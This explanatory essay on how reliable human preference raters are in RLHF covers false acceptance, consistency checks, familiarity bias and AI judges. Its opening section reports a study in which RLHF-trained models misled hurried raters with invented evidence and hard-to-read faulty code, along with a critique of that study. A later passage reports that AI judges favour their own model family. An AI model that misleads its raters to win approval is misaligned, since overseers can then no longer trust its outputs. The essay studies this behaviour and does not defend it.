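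*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training on human approval makes wrong answers harder to spot. It compared models before and after RLHF on two tasks. In the first, 35 experienced readers had three minutes to decide whether a model had correctly answered a question about a long passage. In the second, ten students who knew Python had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct and could run their own tests on it.

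RLHF barely changed how often the models were right, but it made raters accept more wrong answers. On the reading task, the share of wrong answers they accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1% with one reward model and from 46.7% to 70.2% with another. For the programs, it rose from 29.6% to 47.9%. The trained models invented more convincing evidence, and their faulty programs were harder to read and often passed every test the students wrote. The students accepted more of these faulty programs even though they spent longer on them and wrote slightly more tests.

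Chandna, Fluri and Carroll have since criticised the experiment in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*. They examined the code and found that it cut the passages so short during training that the model lacked the text it needed to answer 86–88% of the reading questions. The reward models never received the passages. A model trained this way can only learn to give answers that sound right. When Chandna and colleagues supplied the full text and switched to a newer model in one of the three set-ups, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%, and the model no longer gained reward at the expense of accuracy.

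The critics didn't repeat the human part of the study, and they accept that optimising for people's approval can create an incentive to mislead them. Their criticism undermines the claim that ordinary RLHF produces such persuasive errors, but not the observation that hurried raters accepted most of the wrong answers to the reading questions once the arguments were good enough. Those raters had the passage, but it averaged about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words), which takes most people well over three minutes to read.

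### Lay and expert verdicts on the same outputs

More recent studies also find that raters miss many faults, and some measure mistaken rejections too. In the medical experiment, participants rejected only 5% of the accurate AI answers but accepted 87% of the inaccurate ones as valid. They rejected 19% of the doctors' answers.

In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman, Murali and colleagues, 2026), 86 Python programmers judged assertions, which are lines of code that raise an error if a program's result breaks a stated rule. Whether an assertion is correct is a matter of logic, so the study needed no expert opinion. The programmers correctly judged 74% of the correct assertions and 49% of the incorrect ones, and were about equally confident in both cases. AI-written explanations didn't help overall. Poor explanations made people more confident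 than no explanation did, and less accurate than good explanations did.

Emotional support is harder to judge. In *What Users Cannot See*, Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026) showed 94 US adults replies that GPT-5.6 had written to distressed people on Reddit, and asked whether each reply endorsed the person's account of what happened or who was to blame. Two clinically trained raters both confirmed such an endorsement in 30 cases, but only 18 of these were noticed by most of the lay raters. The lay raters also rated replies in the style of a friend about as helpful as those in the style of a therapist, although the friend-style replies endorsed the user's account more often.

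| Study | Raters reported a problem that wasn't there | Raters missed one that was |
|---|---|---|
| Shekar and colleagues, medical answers | 5% | 87% |
| Kaufman and colleagues, code assertions | 26% | 51% |
| Chi and colleagues, endorsement of the user's account | 14% | 40% |

(Endorsement isn't always a fault, since the user may be right, so the last row measures noticing more than judgement.)

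In all three studies false acceptance was the more common error, but this doesn't mean that most rejections are sound. That depends on how often the AI is right. If g is the share of correct outputs, then at the programmers' error rates

share of rejections that are mistaken = 0.26g / (0.26g + 0.49(1 − g))

The share of rejections that are mistaken rises from 35% when half the outputs are correct to 83% when 90% are correct, even though the raters are just as skilled and still reject bad outputs almost twice as often as good ones. A developer with a good model will therefore find that most rejections are mistaken, and may conclude that raters who reject outputs can't be trusted, even though the other 17% of rejections point to the real errors the developer most needs to find.

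A rater who picks the worse of two answers makes both errors at once. In *Whose Gold?*, Jha (2026) looked at 2,885 pairs of answers on which two crowdworkers agreed with each other and two experts agreed with each other. The crowdworkers and experts chose opposite winners for 9.2% of the pairs. Jha treats this as a minimum, because pairs that produce such agreement are probably the easier ones. The crowd's votes and the experts' votes ranked six models in the same order, but this should do little to reassure a developer training a reward model, which learns from individual votes.

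Agreement among lay raters can't replace an expert check. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (2026) reports ratings of summaries in which crowdworkers' scores correlated at 0.61 to 0.63 with the average of other crowdworkers' scores, but the crowd's overall scores correlated with the experts' at only 0.068. Raters can share a preference for something other than quality. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), evaluators rewarded dense answers with many references, whether or not the references were credible.

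Some comparisons are weaker evidence than they seem. *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026) found that five physicians clearly separated three general-purpose chatbots by their answers to medical questions, while ten lay people rated them about equally. However, the physicians scored accuracy and potential harm, and the lay people scored trustworthiness and ease of understanding. For legal advice, *Objection Overruled! Lay People can Distinguish Large Language Models from Lawyers* (2024) reports that people who didn't know the source were more willing to act on an AI's advice than on lawyers', but this doesn't show whose advice was correct.

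Experts' judgments also need checking. In the study by Shekar and colleagues, physicians who knew which answers came from an AI marked those answers down, while those who didn't know the source rated them about the same as doctors' answers. The developer should hide the source from experts as well as raters. Matching experts closely to the questions also helps. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026) had experts judge answers to questions they had written themselves, because they knew what a full answer required.

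Even then, experts may disagree. The two experts in Jha's main dataset disagreed on 50.1% of all pairs. The clinically trained raters in the emotional support study agreed only weakly about endorsement. When experts disagree on a case, a lay rater who differs from one of them hasn't necessarily misunderstood anything.

### Why ignorance does not settle the matter

Knowing little about a technology is different from misunderstanding what one objects to. The best-known evidence on objectors' knowledge comes from *Extreme opponents of genetically modified foods know the least* (Fernbach, Light and colleagues, 2019). Three of its five authors had also run the survey on absolute opposition to genetically modified food. According to CU Boulder's *Genetically modified food opponents know less than they think, research finds* (2019), the researchers asked more than 2,000 US and European adults how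 well they understood genetically modified food, then tested their knowledge. The strongest opponents rated their understanding highest but scored lowest.

Among strong opponents, those who thought they knew more tended to know less. Fernbach and colleagues found a similar pattern for gene therapy. This is another reason not to rely on people's own reports of how well they understand.

The opponents' ignorance may not explain their opposition. Critics use the term "deficit model" for the view that people oppose a technology because they lack knowledge, and that education should cure this. In *Are GM food opponents stupid?* (2019), Claire Robinson, writing for the campaign site GMWatch, complained that the study seemed to confirm the technology's supporters in their low opinion of their critics.

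The findings don't establish the deficit model. The test measured general scientific literacy, and Fernbach and colleagues included only five items on genetics, such as whether all plants and animals have DNA. A mistake about a fact undermines an objection only if the objection depends on that fact. Someone who objects because a few companies would control the seed supply doesn't need to know about DNA, but someone who fears that eating modified genes will alter her own is relying on a claim about biology, and that reason fails if the claim is wrong. The researchers also didn't find this pattern for attitudes to climate change, so strong opposition doesn't always come with it.

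People can understand how a technology would affect them without understanding how it works. A call-centre worker, for example, might not be able to say what a language model is, but know that most callers have already tried the website and failed. She therefore objects to a chatbot that repeats the information on the website. She can predict the chatbot's effects better than its developer can, but a check that covered only the technology would discard her objection, which is probably the most useful one the developer would get.

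It is easy to make the same mistake with surveys about AI. In *Multinational Attitudes Toward AI in Health Care and Diagnostics Among Hospital Patients*, 77.3% of patients who described themselves as AI experts were confident that AI would improve health care, against 48.5% of all patients. Knowledge may have reassured them, but people who like AI may also learn more about it or rate their knowledge more generously. What someone has learned also matters, since the survey by Mun and colleagues found that people who know more about AI ethics tend to be less accepting of AI.

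Some people refuse AI even though they rate its output highly. Participants in *Can LLMs Address Mental Health Questions?* (2025) rated AI answers above those of licensed therapists on every quality measured, but still strongly preferred to seek help from a human therapist. They hadn't underestimated the answers, so testing their understanding of the answers would not explain their refusal. They may doubt that good answers are enough for effective therapy, or want a person to be responsible for their care.

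### When the check is at fault

A comprehension check can produce the result its designer hoped for, most easily by testing only the people who objected, which breaks the rule of symmetry. If the programmers in the study by Kaufman and colleagues judged equal numbers of correct and incorrect assertions, they would approve about 63% of them. If a developer then removed only the mistaken rejections, approval would rise to 72%, although only half the assertions were correct. Removing the mistaken approvals as well would lower it to 60%.

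Comprehension questions can include the developer's opinion. For example, a rater who has seen the assistant hedge on correct answers may reasonably answer no to "Does the hedging make the assistant more honest?" If the developer marks that answer wrong, the check removes people for disagreeing. Good questions have answers that both supporters and opponents of the behaviour would accept. The developer can test this by having someone who rejected the behaviour review the questions before use.

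Practice examples need the same care. *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (2021) notes that the examples chosen for training or feedback can bias raters, and cites research in which spreading the correct answers evenly across the labels worked best. If the hedged answer wins in every practice example, raters will learn to pass by approving hedges.

A developer should also look at who fails the check. If most of them are reading in a second language, the questions may be testing their English. The developer can reword or translate the questions and repeat the check. If these raters still fail more often than others, they may be finding the assistant itself hard to follow. A phrase such as "I can't rule that out" is easy to misread, and users with the same first language will misread it too. If the developer then discarded these raters' votes, it would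 miss a fault in the assistant that it could fix.

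## Checking that the answer is stable

A rater can understand both answers and still have no settled view of them. If she rejects the doubting assistant on Monday and picks it on Thursday, though the assistant hasn't changed, her first vote is weak evidence of an objection. The developer can check for this by asking her again, which takes little effort and doesn't require knowing which answer is correct. A changed answer is hard to interpret, though, because people also change their minds when they are torn, tired or better informed.

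### Four ways to ask again

Ghafouri and colleagues propose four consistency checks. Each changes something that shouldn't matter to a person with a settled preference.

| What changes | With the doubting assistant | What failure suggests |
|---|---|---|
| The time | The same pair of answers a week later | The rater has no view |
| The wording | "I can't be sure" in place of "I'm not certain" | She builds a preference from whatever the wording brings to mind |
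| The order | The hedged answer on the left, then on the right | She is putting in little effort or judging by position |
| The item | Hedged answers to other, related questions | She has no general position, or one that is still forming |

The last check is the hardest to interpret, because someone has to decide which questions are related. A rater who welcomes hedges in medical answers but dislikes them in recipes may be consistent.

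The score on a repeat check is the share of repeated pairs of answers on which a rater picks the same answer both times. Someone clicking at random scores about 50%. It helps to repeat each pair at a later time and with the answers swapped, because a rater who always clicks the left-hand answer would score 100% if the order stayed the same and 0% if it were reversed.

Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5–8% of each rater's items, with at least 20 other items before each repeat, and using 15–20 repeats per rater. In their example, 5% repetition adds $250 to the cost of a $5,000 task. This many repeats is enough to estimate how stable a group's answers are, but gives only a rough estimate for any one person. If a rater gives the same answer on 16 of 20 repeats, her true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 58% to 92%. Someone clicking at random would match on 14 or more of the 20 about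 6% of the time.

### How often people contradict themselves

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for contradictions in two existing datasets by finding pairs of very similar items that the same person had scored. In PRISM, people scored chatbot answers out of 100. In *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 people each scored the same 150 prompts from 0 (harmless) to 100 (most harmful). The two scores were at least 15 points apart in 19.9% of the PRISM pairs and 35.7% of the PluriHarms pairs.

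Both figures probably overstate how often people contradict themselves. Only 65 of the 136 conflicting PRISM pairs contained identical answers, so the answers in the other pairs may have deserved different scores. PluriHarms has no repeated prompts, and Ghafouri and colleagues judged that four of its seven matched pairs differed in a way that mattered. In one pair, for example, one prompt asked about gaining the trust of children under 12 and the other about gaining the trust of teenagers.

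In the three remaining PluriHarms pairs, both prompts made the same request in different words, and 29% of the paired scores differed by more than 15 points. One person gave 100 to one request for help overriding a reactor's safety systems and 0 to the other version. However, a single researcher decided which prompts were equivalent, and a rater might reasonably disagree. For example, only one of the two requests about finding flaws in an app specified "without exploiting them".

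The strictest test covered 44 cases in PRISM where someone scored the same answer from the same model to the same prompt at least 15 points apart. The researchers classed 25 of these (57%) as non-attitudes and 14 (32%) as preferences built on the spot. They attributed four to confusion about the task and one to a real but unsettled opinion. In a typical non-attitude, one person scored the same polite reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100.

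This sample is very small and includes only people who had contradicted themselves, so it can't show how common non-attitudes are among raters generally. The researchers also classified the cases themselves, largely by asking whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about the content. As a result, they classified all 18 cases about greetings and similar small talk as non-attitudes, but none of the 18 involving opinions, values or creative tasks. The objections that developers worry about are mostly of the second kind, so the 57% figure shouldn't be applied to them.

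*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports a more direct retest. Participants compared two answers to questions from their own ChatGPT histories, one of which used stored information about them. Ten people returned after three days and judged 75 of the pairs again. They preferred the same answer 68% of the time. This rose to 74% when they had first called one answer "much better" and fell to 59% when they had called it "slightly better". A move to "about the same" counted as a change, so the changes weren't necessarily reversals. Recording the strength of each preference is therefore useful, even if the dataset later reduces it to a win or a loss.

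Votes that reflect only a weak preference can do a lot of damage when used to train a reward model. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) reversed 30% of the labels in a preference dataset before training reward models on it. The reward signal stayed largely intact when the reversed labels were on the clearest pairs, but was nearly destroyed when they were on the closest pairs. The usual measure of a reward model's accuracy is poor at detecting corrupted labels. It fell by only 0.9 percentage points when Wu reversed a random 10% of them.

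Some judgements are much steadier. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people rated how similar two answers were, then rated some pairs again after a substantial delay, with the order reversed. Their own ratings were highly stable, but they agreed only modestly with one another (0.37 for overall similarity, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). So disagreement among raters does not prove that any of them lacks a view.

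### Consistent raters who saw more harm

Removing inconsistent raters can increase the level of objection. In PluriHarms, Ghafouri and colleagues split the raters at the median of an inconsistency score, and the more consistent half rated the prompts 13 points more harmful on average. Filtering out the inconsistent raters flipped the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. Since the average rose, most of those flips were presumably towards "harmful".

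The paper's headline figure of 18.6% appears to add two separate counts together. Its appendix describes a simulation that repeatedly drew five raters and took a majority vote. Of 150 prompts, 17 (11%) changed verdict when only the consistent half of the raters could vote, and another 11 changed when only the inconsistent half could vote.

There is a bigger problem with the inconsistency score, which doesn't use repeated questions. It takes all the prompts on one theme, such as privacy, and compares how much a person's scores vary within that theme with how much they vary across random sets of prompts:

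inconsistency = variance within the theme / variance expected in a random set

Suppose one rater gives 90 or more to anything that mentions children, while another gives 20 to a parent's question about online safety and 95 to a request for help deceiving a child. The second rater gets the worse score, although she has read the prompts more carefully. This could happen often, because Li and colleagues chose prompts ranging from benign to clearly harmful. Some of the 13-point gap may reflect the difference between people who judge by topic and people who judge case by case.

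Even with that doubt, the result is a good reason not to treat "noisy" and "objecting" as the same thing. The inconsistent raters don't belong to an obvious group either. Li and colleagues found that education, gender, politics and experience of online abuse all helped predict how harmful people found the prompts, but Ghafouri and colleagues found that such traits barely predicted inconsistency. A developer who filters raters should compare the verdicts before and after filtering, and check which opinions were removed along with the raters.

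### Separating a person's noise from real disagreement

Developers can also correct the totals without removing anyone. *The Disagreement Deconvolution* (Gordon, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) introduced a method that uses repeated questions to estimate how much of a split vote comes from people disagreeing with themselves. The method defines a person's primary label as the answer she would give most often if she judged the same item many times with no memory of earlier attempts, and it counts any other answer as a slip.

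With two options, people contradict themselves when exactly one of their two answers is a slip. If p is the chance of a slip and r is the share of repeats on which people contradict themselves, then

r = 2p(1 − p), so p = (1 − √(1 − 2r)) / 2

Suppose raters say whether they object to the doubting assistant, and 18% of repeated questions get a different answer the second time. The formula gives p = (1 − √0.64) / 2 = 10%. If o is the observed share of objections, the estimated share of people whose primary label is an objection is

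(o − p) / (1 − 2p)

If 30% of people say they object, the corrected share is 0.20 / 0.80 = 25%. Nine in ten of that 25% will say they object, which gives 22.5 points, and one in ten of the other 75% will say so by mistake, which gives 7.5. These add up to the observed 30%.

| Observed objections | Estimate after removing slips |
|---|---|
| 8% | 0% |
| 30% | 25% |
| 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 62.5% |

The correction shrinks minority objections and enlarges majority ones. It can erase a small minority, because it sets negative results to zero. Gordon and colleagues reduce this risk by estimating slips separately for clear-cut and contested items, because people contradict themselves more on contested ones.

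When an objection is rare, it is safer to check how many of the objectors object again when re-asked. If eight people in a hundred object and all eight meant it, about seven should object again, compared with only about one if all eight objected by mistake. The developer should also re-ask some of the people who accepted, because a few of them will have accepted by mistake.

Gordon and colleagues applied the method to 1.8 million online comments that people had rated as toxic or not, using about 100,000 repeated ratings. The average slip rate was 12%. A hypothetical perfect classifier that always gave the majority's verdict matched 41% of the individual "toxic" verdicts before the correction and 49% after it. So about half of the settled "toxic" verdicts were about comments that most raters found acceptable. Noise explained some of the disagreement, but most of it remained.

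The correction is approximate. When Gordon and colleagues checked it against the most frequent answers of people who had rated a comment at least three times, it had moved the accuracy figure only 27% of the way to the one based on those answers. For datasets without repeat ratings, they offer a shortcut that predicts each person's answers from those of similar people and counts the misses as slips. This treats an unusual but settled opinion as a mistake. On a dataset of adult content ratings, the estimated slip rate was 5% using repeat ratings and 23% using the shortcut. Repeat ratings are therefore a better way to find sincere objectors.

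Low agreement between raters is easy to misread unless the same people rate the same items more than once. In *Same Words, Different Judgments* (Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly, 2026), people scored pairs of chatbot answers, either as text or read aloud. The reliability of a single rater was 0.24 for text and 0.31 for audio, where 1 would mean that every difference in scores came from the answers themselves. Averaging about nine raters raised it to 0.74 and 0.81. But these figures measure agreement between people, so they don't separate the shortfall caused by inconsistent raters from the shortfall caused by raters with different tastes, and averaging hides both.

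### The rater's state

The chance of a slip can also depend on how the rater is feeling. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* hypothesises that strain or distress biases raters' choices in a consistent direction, for instance towards replies that offer immediate validation. If so, tired raters might favour an agreeable assistant more than they would after a week off.

Collecting more votes wouldn't fix this. Suppose a fifth of the votes come from strained raters, who are 15 percentage points more likely than usual to choose the agreeable answer. That answer's overall share rises by 0.2 × 15 = 3 percentage points, whether there are a thousand votes or a million. Shared working conditions would also reduce how much information the votes provide. By the paper's illustrative calculation, 1,000 raters in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, provide about as much information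 as 48 independent raters.

So far there is no direct evidence that this happens to people who compare AI answers. The indirect evidence is mainly reports of strain among content moderators, who often work under similar arrangements. There are smaller signs of drift in other labelling work. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026), three people labelled batches of text, and two of them increasingly gave the same label several times in a row. Their longest runs came in the batches where agreement fell most steeply. Broukhim and colleagues found that people got faster over 20 comparisons but their scores did not drift. The session may have been too short for fatigue to show.

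People can give mostly the same answers when asked again, even if their overall rate of objection changes from day to day. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026) had two people label uses of antithesis in research papers, with "annoying" among the labels. The first person gave the same label on 61 of 80 hidden repeats, and the second on 67. Yet the second person called 5.6% of recent items annoying in one batch and 10.0% in another, labelled on a different day. Because the items came in random order, the change affected every group of papers alike. A developer who had everyone rate the old assistant first and the doubting one a week later could mistake a similar change for an objection to the doubting assistant.

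For the same reason, at least some repeats should happen on a different day. A rater who is exhausted for the whole session may still answer consistently within it.

### Raters who defend a choice they did not make

Asking people to explain an answer can't replace asking the question again. In choice blindness experiments, researchers secretly replace a person's choice with the option she rejected and ask her to explain it. Many people don't notice the swap and give reasons for a choice they never made. Wu cites earlier studies in which participants noticed 13% of swaps between photographs of faces and 33% to 50% of swaps involving their moral opinions.

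Wu tried this on the kind of comparison used in RLHF. Fifty people each compared 20 pairs of answers and explained ten of their choices. For four of those ten, the page showed the rejected answer under a heading that said they had selected it. Participants didn't report the swap in 91% of these 200 cases, and 39 people missed all four. One participant had chosen a sensible explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star. When shown the other answer, which wrongly described Lucifer as a planet, the participant praised it as specific and accurate.

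People may have noticed more than the 91% figure suggests. The language models that coded the responses counted a swap as detected only if the participant explicitly said the page had the wrong answer, and a paid participant might assume a website error and carry on. About 40% of participants showed some awareness of the swaps, and some of the reasons people gave fitted the answer they had originally chosen. The page also showed only one answer, so people had to remember a short, unfamiliar text that they may not have cared about. Detection rates were higher for moral opinions, which suggests that people may be harder to fool about things that matter to them.

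A fluent reason is poor evidence that the rater had that reason when she voted. The developer can keep both answers on the screen while she explains, and ask her to point to the words that decided it. If she gives the same reason when she sees the pair again days later, that is stronger evidence. Secret swaps are useful for research but a bad routine check because they deceive the raters. Earlier experiments also found that a swap could change what people chose afterwards, so the developer would have to keep those raters' later votes out of the training data too.

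### What a stable answer can hide

A rater who fails a check may still have something to say. One person in PRISM gave a neutral reply about whether a celebrity was a good role model a score of 87, and later 54. The reply could reasonably seem balanced or evasive. A rater who finds hedges both honest and tiresome may waver in the same way, and the developer would lose both considerations by deleting her votes. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend excluding or downweighting non-attitudes, but improving the questions when people form their preferences as they answer. Here the developer could ask about honesty and ease of reading separately. A rater may also have learned something between the two votes, so it is worth asking why her answer changed.

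Passing a repeat test doesn't show that raters understand the question the same way. Two raters can each apply "helpful" consistently for months while one takes it to mean informative and the other supportive. Repeating the test won't reveal the difference, but interviewing them about how they interpret the question might.

A stable answer can still be biased. Someone who has read confident prose all her life will probably still prefer it a week later, even if the question is reworded and the options switch sides of the screen. The four checks can show that someone has no real opinion, but they can't detect status quo bias because none of them changes which assistant is the current one. A person who picks whichever option is presented as current will answer consistently as long as the developer keeps presenting the same one as current.

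## Measuring how far familiarity drives the ratings

Repeat checks can't detect a taste for the familiar, so the developer has to vary familiarity to find out how much it adds to a rater's vote. The developer can compare more and less predictable answers, hide where an answer came from, or let people use the new assistant for a while. These methods can show fairly easily that people approve of the familiar, but showing that they are wrong to do so is much harder.

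### Predictable answers get higher ratings

People tend to like things more after encountering them repeatedly, which psychologists call the mere-exposure effect. They also tend to judge text that is easy to process as truer and better. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue that such tendencies produce typicality bias in raters, and they try to measure it.

Their yardstick is a base model, a language model that has learned to predict large amounts of text but has had no training on people's preferences. The more probable it finds an answer, the more typical that answer presumably is. Zhang and colleagues assume that

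reward = true quality + α × log(probability of the answer under the base model) + noise

When α is positive, raters give the more typical of two equally good answers a higher score, and when it is zero, typicality does not affect their scores.

To estimate α, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a public dataset in which people rated answers for correctness and overall helpfulness. Among 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with the same correctness rating, the more predictable answer tended to get the higher helpfulness rating. They estimated α at 0.57 with the base model Llama 3.1 405B and 0.65 with the base model GLM 4.5, each with a standard error of 0.07. An answer that was one standard deviation more predictable than the other had about a 59% chance of getting the higher rating.

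In four other preference datasets, the preferred answer was the more predictable one in roughly 52% to 62% of pairs. This is weaker evidence, because the comparison didn't control for correctness and GPT-4 labelled one of the datasets.

The developer of the doubting assistant can use α to estimate how much of a vote familiarity could explain. Suppose 60% of raters prefer the plain answers, and those answers average 0.3 higher in log-probability per token. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a 60% share means a lead of 0.405 points. Typicality would account for 0.57 × 0.3 = 0.171 points, leaving 0.234, which corresponds to a 56% share. So even if all of α is bias, most raters would still prefer the plain answers without it.

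### How training can magnify the preference

RLHF usually includes a penalty for moving away from the base model, so that the model doesn't chase reward into strange territory. Training then maximises

average reward − β × (divergence from the base model)

where β sets the strength of the penalty. This problem has a known solution:

trained probability ∝ base probability × exp(reward / β)

The reward contains α × log(base probability). Dividing that by β and taking the exponential gives the base probability raised to the power α/β. The noise term is the same for every answer to a given prompt, so it cancels. What remains is

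trained probability ∝ (base probability)^γ × exp(true quality / β), where γ = 1 + α/β

Any positive α makes γ larger than 1, which moves probability towards the answers that were already most likely. For example, if α is 0.4 and β is 0.1, then γ is 5. If the base model gives two equally good answers probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, the trained model gives them probabilities of about 0.88 and 0.12, because 0.6⁵ is about 0.078 and 0.4⁵ is about 0.010.

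| γ | More typical answer | Less typical answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no typicality bias) | 60% | 40% |
| 2 | 69% | 31% |
| 5 | 88% | 12% |
| 10 | 98% | 2% |

A modest difference in quality can cancel this effect. With the same α and β, the two answers get equal shares if the less typical one's true quality is 0.2 points higher, a gap at which raters who judged on quality alone would choose it 55% of the time. Typicality therefore matters most where many answers are about equally good. In one of the paper's examples, a model asked five times for a joke about coffee gives the same one each time, about a coffee that got mugged. Zhang and colleagues found that asking models for several answers with their probabilities made their creative writing 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse, so the trained models could still produce the less typical answers.

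The measured values of α can't be used directly in the formula for γ, though. Zhang and colleagues estimated α from the average log-probability per token, but the derivation uses the log-probability of the whole answer, which is the sum over all its tokens. If raters respond to the average, and every answer is n tokens long, the exponent is 1 + α/(nβ). With α at 0.57, β at 0.1 and 100-token answers, the exponent is 1.06, compared with 6.7 under the original formula. Training would still favour predictable answers, but far less strongly than the original formula implies.

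Training a model to imitate example answers can also make its writing more predictable. Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026), in *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, followed two families of small models through training and used an outside model to measure how surprising their stories were. Zephyr's stories were 24.9% less surprising per token after the imitation stage than at the start, and 24.0% less surprising after the next stage, which uses preferences. The figures for the other family, OLMo-2, were 9.2% and 7.0%. By this measure, the preference stage did not make the stories more predictable, although they did become more familiar to each family's own trained model after that stage.

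Models also don't always produce too narrow a range of outputs. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026) found in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* that some models wrote more varied programs than people did, while others wrote less varied ones. Training on more human examples moved both kinds of model towards the human level. Repetitive output alone doesn't show that the raters were biased.

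### Whether α measures a bias

Two answers with the same correctness rating can still differ in clarity, completeness, tone and length. Predictable sentences are often easier to follow, and raters can reasonably score an answer higher for that, so some of α probably reflects real differences in quality.

The estimate could also be too low. The correctness ratings come from people, and people overlook errors in confident prose, as the crowdworkers did in the study by Hosking and colleagues. If raters also overlook errors in predictable prose, the more predictable answer in a pair matched for correctness is slightly less correct than the other, and matching hides part of the bias.

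Ratings of fiction show a similar but weak pattern. In *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*, Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026) collected blind ratings of 100 stories by people and 100 by language models. More predictable stories scored slightly higher on almost every quality. The strongest correlation, with effectiveness, had an absolute value of 0.23, so predictability accounted for only about 5% of the variation in the rankings. Tutone and colleagues suggest that readers may find very unpredictable stories disjointed.

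The obvious experiment is to compare stories that differ only in predictability. Nik Khah and Bahreini tried to make such pairs with one of their models and couldn't. Asking the model for an improbable story had no effect on predictability. Making its word choices more random did lower predictability, but it also produced a story in which a river hasn't existed for centuries and has just been erased from a map. They also tried pairing ordinary stories that happened to differ in predictability, but two of the four less predictable ones they read had serious breaks in logic. The two researchers preferred the more predictable story in six of the eight pairs they read blind. With only eight pairs, some chosen for being extreme, this doesn't measure taste, but it does show how someone could have a good reason to prefer predictable stories.

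Controlled rewriting may work better for short answers. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025), a language model rewrote each answer to exaggerate one feature, such as jargon or vagueness, then rewrote the result to remove it. Because both versions had been rewritten, side effects of rewriting were less likely to explain a preference between them. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature. Averaged over five features, people slightly disliked the exaggerated versions (a correlation of −0.12), while a reward model trained on preference data tended to score them higher (+0.36). Bharadwaj and colleagues also found that, in the ordinary training data, people had chosen the answer with more jargon slightly more often. Those answers may have been better in other ways, so such data alone doesn't show that raters like jargon.

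The developer of the doubting assistant could do the same with hedges, comparing "I'm not sure" with "my confidence in this is low" in otherwise identical answers. If raters reject only the second, they are reacting to the phrase. If they reject both equally, unfamiliar wording isn't the reason, although they might still be unused to assistants that hedge at all.

A base model's probabilities also describe what is typical of text in general, but raters differ in what they usually read. If typicality bias explains why raters reject hedges, those who spend their days reading medical research, where hedges are common, should mind them less than those who mostly read advertising. The developer can check this by comparing the two groups' ratings.

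### AI judges have familiar text of their own

Recent experiments suggest that language models, which many developers use in place of human raters, can't serve as a neutral standard for measuring people's bias towards familiar text. Comparing the models' ratings with people's would reveal the human bias only if the models didn't share it.

Tutone and colleagues gave an AI judge the same unlabelled stories that people had rated. The judge scored the AI-written stories significantly higher on all 11 qualities, while people scored them significantly higher on only two, authenticity and elaboration.

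| Quality (out of 5) | People: human stories | People: AI stories | AI judge: human stories | AI judge: AI stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Originality | 3.13 | 3.18 | 4.68 | 5.00 |
| Surprise | 3.20 | 3.07 | 4.77 | 4.90 |
| Creativity | 3.16 | 3.27 | 4.90 | 5.00 |

The judge even gave lower originality scores to the stories it found harder to predict.

AI judges also favour answers from their own model family. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had four families of models judge one another's answers in 9,312 comparisons. Judges gave their own family 6.7 percentage points more support than they gave the others. Text from their own family was also about twice as predictable to them, per token. Adjusting for predictability reduced the family effect by 61%. Awuni and colleagues don't treat this as proof that predictability causes the preference, since text from the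 same family may have other features that its judges like.

Whether AI judges pick up this taste in training is less clear. Nik Khah and Bahreini tested their models as judges at every stage and found no detectable shift towards predictable stories, though their data could have missed a shift of about five percentage points on the most unequal pairs. Training did make the judges worse at applying the word "creative". When asked which of two texts was more creative, one trained judge chose a scrambled story over the original 87% of the time. A developer who replaces human raters with AI judges to avoid familiarity bias may therefore get a different familiarity bias, along with odder errors like this one.

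The method Awuni and colleagues used to isolate favouritism would also work on people. They took one family's answers at a time and compared how much different judges supported them. This matters because some families write better answers, so a judge could support its own family more than others without favouring it. A developer could take the old assistant's answers and compare votes from people who have used it for a year with votes from people who never have. Both groups would be judging the same answers, so quality couldn't explain a gap between them. The gap could still reflect something that experienced users know and newcomers don't.

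### Hiding the source

Telling people where a text came from can change their rating of it. *People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian* (Myers and Everett, 2025, *Cognition*) reports that people trusted human advisers on moral dilemmas more than AI advisers, even when the advice was identical (Shryock, 2025, *People are skeptical of AI's role in moral decision-making, study finds*). People who agreed with the AI's advice still expected to disagree with the AI in future.

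When they didn't know the source, raters in *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026) tended to prefer scientific texts that a language model had improved, mainly because the texts were clearer and more exciting. Yet participants who gave their views on AI writing were generally negative about it.

To measure the effect of a label, a developer can show some raters the texts without a source and others the same texts with the true source, so no rater is deceived. The test works best with texts by people as well as by AI, because a human label may raise ratings just as an AI label lowers them. Suppose labelling lowers the ratings of AI texts from 5.0 to 4.4 and raises those of human texts from 5.0 to 5.2. The labels have then created a gap of 0.8 points between texts that raters liked equally without them. The same design works for two versions of an assistant, and users have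 already been able to compare GPT-4o with GPT-5 blind.

Raters may work out the source even when it's hidden. In the study of scientific writing, most participants guessed which text in a pair was the AI's from clues such as punctuation, bullet lists and a narrow vocabulary, though they weren't very sure. The developer should ask raters to guess the source after they vote. If they guess better than chance, the test wasn't fully blind, and the developer should separately analyse the votes of people who recognised the old assistant.

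### When authorship is a fair thing to care about

A label effect is a bias if raters rely on the label instead of something they could judge directly. Whether a program passes its tests, for example, doesn't depend on who wrote it. If reviewers reject working code only when they know it came from an AI, the developer should hide who wrote the code and use the blind verdict.

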